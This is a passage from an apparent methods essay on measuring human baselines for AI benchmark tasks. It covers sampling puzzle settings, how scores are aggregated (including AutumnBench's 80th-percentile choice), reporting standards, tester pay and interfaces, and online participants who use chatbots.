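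Researchers should also sample each setting separately, especially the extremes. People in the *Spatial-IQ* study correctly counted the objects in 95.5% of structures that had four to eight, but in only 69.1% of those that had 26 or more. A sample of only small structures would have made the task look easier than it is. Similarly, sampling only River Crossing puzzles with five pairs could not have revealed that six pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three.

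Another choice is how many people should try each puzzle. If 300 people each try a different one and 285 succeed, the average success rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. People might have slipped at random on one puzzle in 20, or 5% of the puzzles might be impossible. Giving the 15 failed puzzles to several more people would show which explanation is right, and would take far fewer attempts than having several people try all 300.

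### Which people a model has to beat

A human score also depends on how researchers combine different people's results. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a test with 43 small grid worlds. Players explore a world freely and then face a problem, such as choosing the missing part of a picture, noticing when a rule changes or reaching a target arrangement. The researchers recruited 517 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and collected 20 attempts at each of 129 problems. The "human" score for each problem is the 80th percentile of its 20 attempts.

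They chose this instead of the average because results varied widely, and they believed that the variation often came from differences in effort rather than ability. This is a fair concern, since a participant who clicks through a task without thinking reveals nothing about its difficulty. But on problems that people either solve or don't, the choice has a large effect:

| People who solve the problem | Average | Median | 80th percentile | Best |
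|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A problem that three quarters of the participants get wrong can therefore count as one that "humans" solve perfectly. In the missing-picture problems, players choose from six options. If all 20 people guessed at random, there would be about a 23% chance that at least five were right, which would make the human score 100%. Warrier and colleagues removed people who failed attention and comprehension checks, so the remaining participants probably guessed much less. Still, the baseline represents an imaginary person who does better than most participants on every problem, and each model had only one attempt.

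AI GameStore compared models with the median player, while ARC-AGI-3 at first compared them with the second-best. Either can be a valid baseline, but a score from the top of the human range does not support a claim about most people.

A reporting standard from 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), contains rules that would make such choices visible. It covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but its rules for human baselines would suit easy tasks as well:

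- State how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them.
- Give their results, and explain any summary other than the mean or the measure used for the model.
- Describe the testing conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences from the model's test.
- If there is no human baseline, explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference.

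Warrier and colleagues explain their unusual summary, so readers can at least judge it. The last rule would affect many puzzle generators, because their makers call the tasks easy without any human scores.

### Boredom, pay, interfaces and chatbots

Some human errors come from the way researchers run the test. Rim and colleagues' annotators answered 100 questions of one kind in a row, after three practice questions with the answers shown. Practice and repetition help people learn the task, an advantage the models didn't have, but a hundred similar questions are also boring. Publishing separate results for the first and last 20 questions would help show which effect was stronger.

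Testers paid a fixed amount have little reason to check their work, while a bonus for every solved task can encourage them to rush, as some of ARC Prize's testers apparently did. Paying for accuracy on a fixed number of tasks would avoid both problems.

The interface can change the result more than the task does. When Rim and colleagues' annotators typed in the number of visible objects, they were right 76.8% of the time. When they chose among five colored versions of the picture, they scored 99.3% after a correction for guessing. Choosing a picture is a different task from counting, so the higher score doesn't prove that people can count the objects. In AutumnBench, the worlds kept moving at three to eight frames per second while people played, whereas models had no time limit. On the other hand, people saw a picture, while the models got lists of color names.

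Participants who work online can also paste a task into a chatbot. Ordinary attention checks won't reliably catch them, because a chatbot can pass those too. On most tests this would raise the human score, but here it can lower it, because the search has selected tasks that models fail. Suppose 95% of people can do a task, but a fifth of the panel uses a model that always gets it wrong. The panel would score 76%, and the researchers might wrongly discard the task.

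A participant who repeatedly gives the same odd wrong answers as a model may be using AI, though people and models can also fall for the same trick. Testing people in person, as ARC Prize did, is a better safeguard but costs more. Researchers could compromise by testing a small group in person and checking whether the online panel does about as well.

### Starting with the simplest version

Rim and colleagues also used a check that needs very few people. Before the main test, they gave models three very simple structures: a single object, two stacked objects, and a cube of eight. If a model got any of these wrong, they blamed the instructions rather than the model. The leading text models passed, and every annotator passed on the first attempt.

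This is good evidence that the instructions are clear and that the grading program can read the answers. It also rules out the possibility that later failures happened because the model never understood what to do. Someone who builds a generator can do the same with almost no extra work by running it at its smallest setting.

But the check doesn't show that larger versions are easy for people, whose scores fell as the structures got larger. It also doesn't catch every mistake in the instructions. The models took the multiple-choice version of the two-view task with opening instructions that said the options showed the second view, when they showed the first.

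The check is most convincing when models fail a version of a task only slightly larger than one they passed. In the *Spatial-IQ* study, the models together got 31.5% right on the smallest structures and 1.0% on the largest. The smallest structures are still better examples of an easy task that AI fails, because people rarely miscounted them.

### When fewer people will do

How much human testing a task needs depends mainly on how much it has in common with tasks that people have already tried.

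| Task | Reasonable human check |
|---|---|
| A one-off question that models fail | Several people on that question |
| A new generator | People at the smallest, middle and largest settings, plus a sample of the puzzles that models fail |
| More puzzles from a tested generator, with the same settings | A small sample of the puzzles that models fail |
| Larger settings, new wording or a new interface | A new sample of people |

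Most questions that language models write are one-offs, because no shared rule connects them. A model's prediction of difficulty can help decide which questions to test first, but models underestimate how hard questions are for people, so a prediction of "easy" shouldn't replace the test. If six people try a question and all answer it correctly, that is enough to show that most people can answer it.

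Researchers can test just a small sample of a generator's puzzles on people if three conditions hold. First, the program must guarantee the answers, so that the test only has to show that people find the puzzles easy. Second, people must have tried puzzles from the full range of settings that the researchers plan to use. Third, if the puzzles were selected in a way that favors hard or broken ones, the sample must come from the puzzles left after that selection. Once people have tried some of a generator's puzzles, a model's ranking of the rest by difficulty may also help, since people and models can agree fairly well within a single family of puzzles.

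Whether researchers need to test tasks on people also depends on what they want to claim. A correct answer key is enough to show that a model miscounts. To claim that the model fails at something most people can do, researchers also need evidence about people, and no substitute tested so far provides it for a new kind of task.
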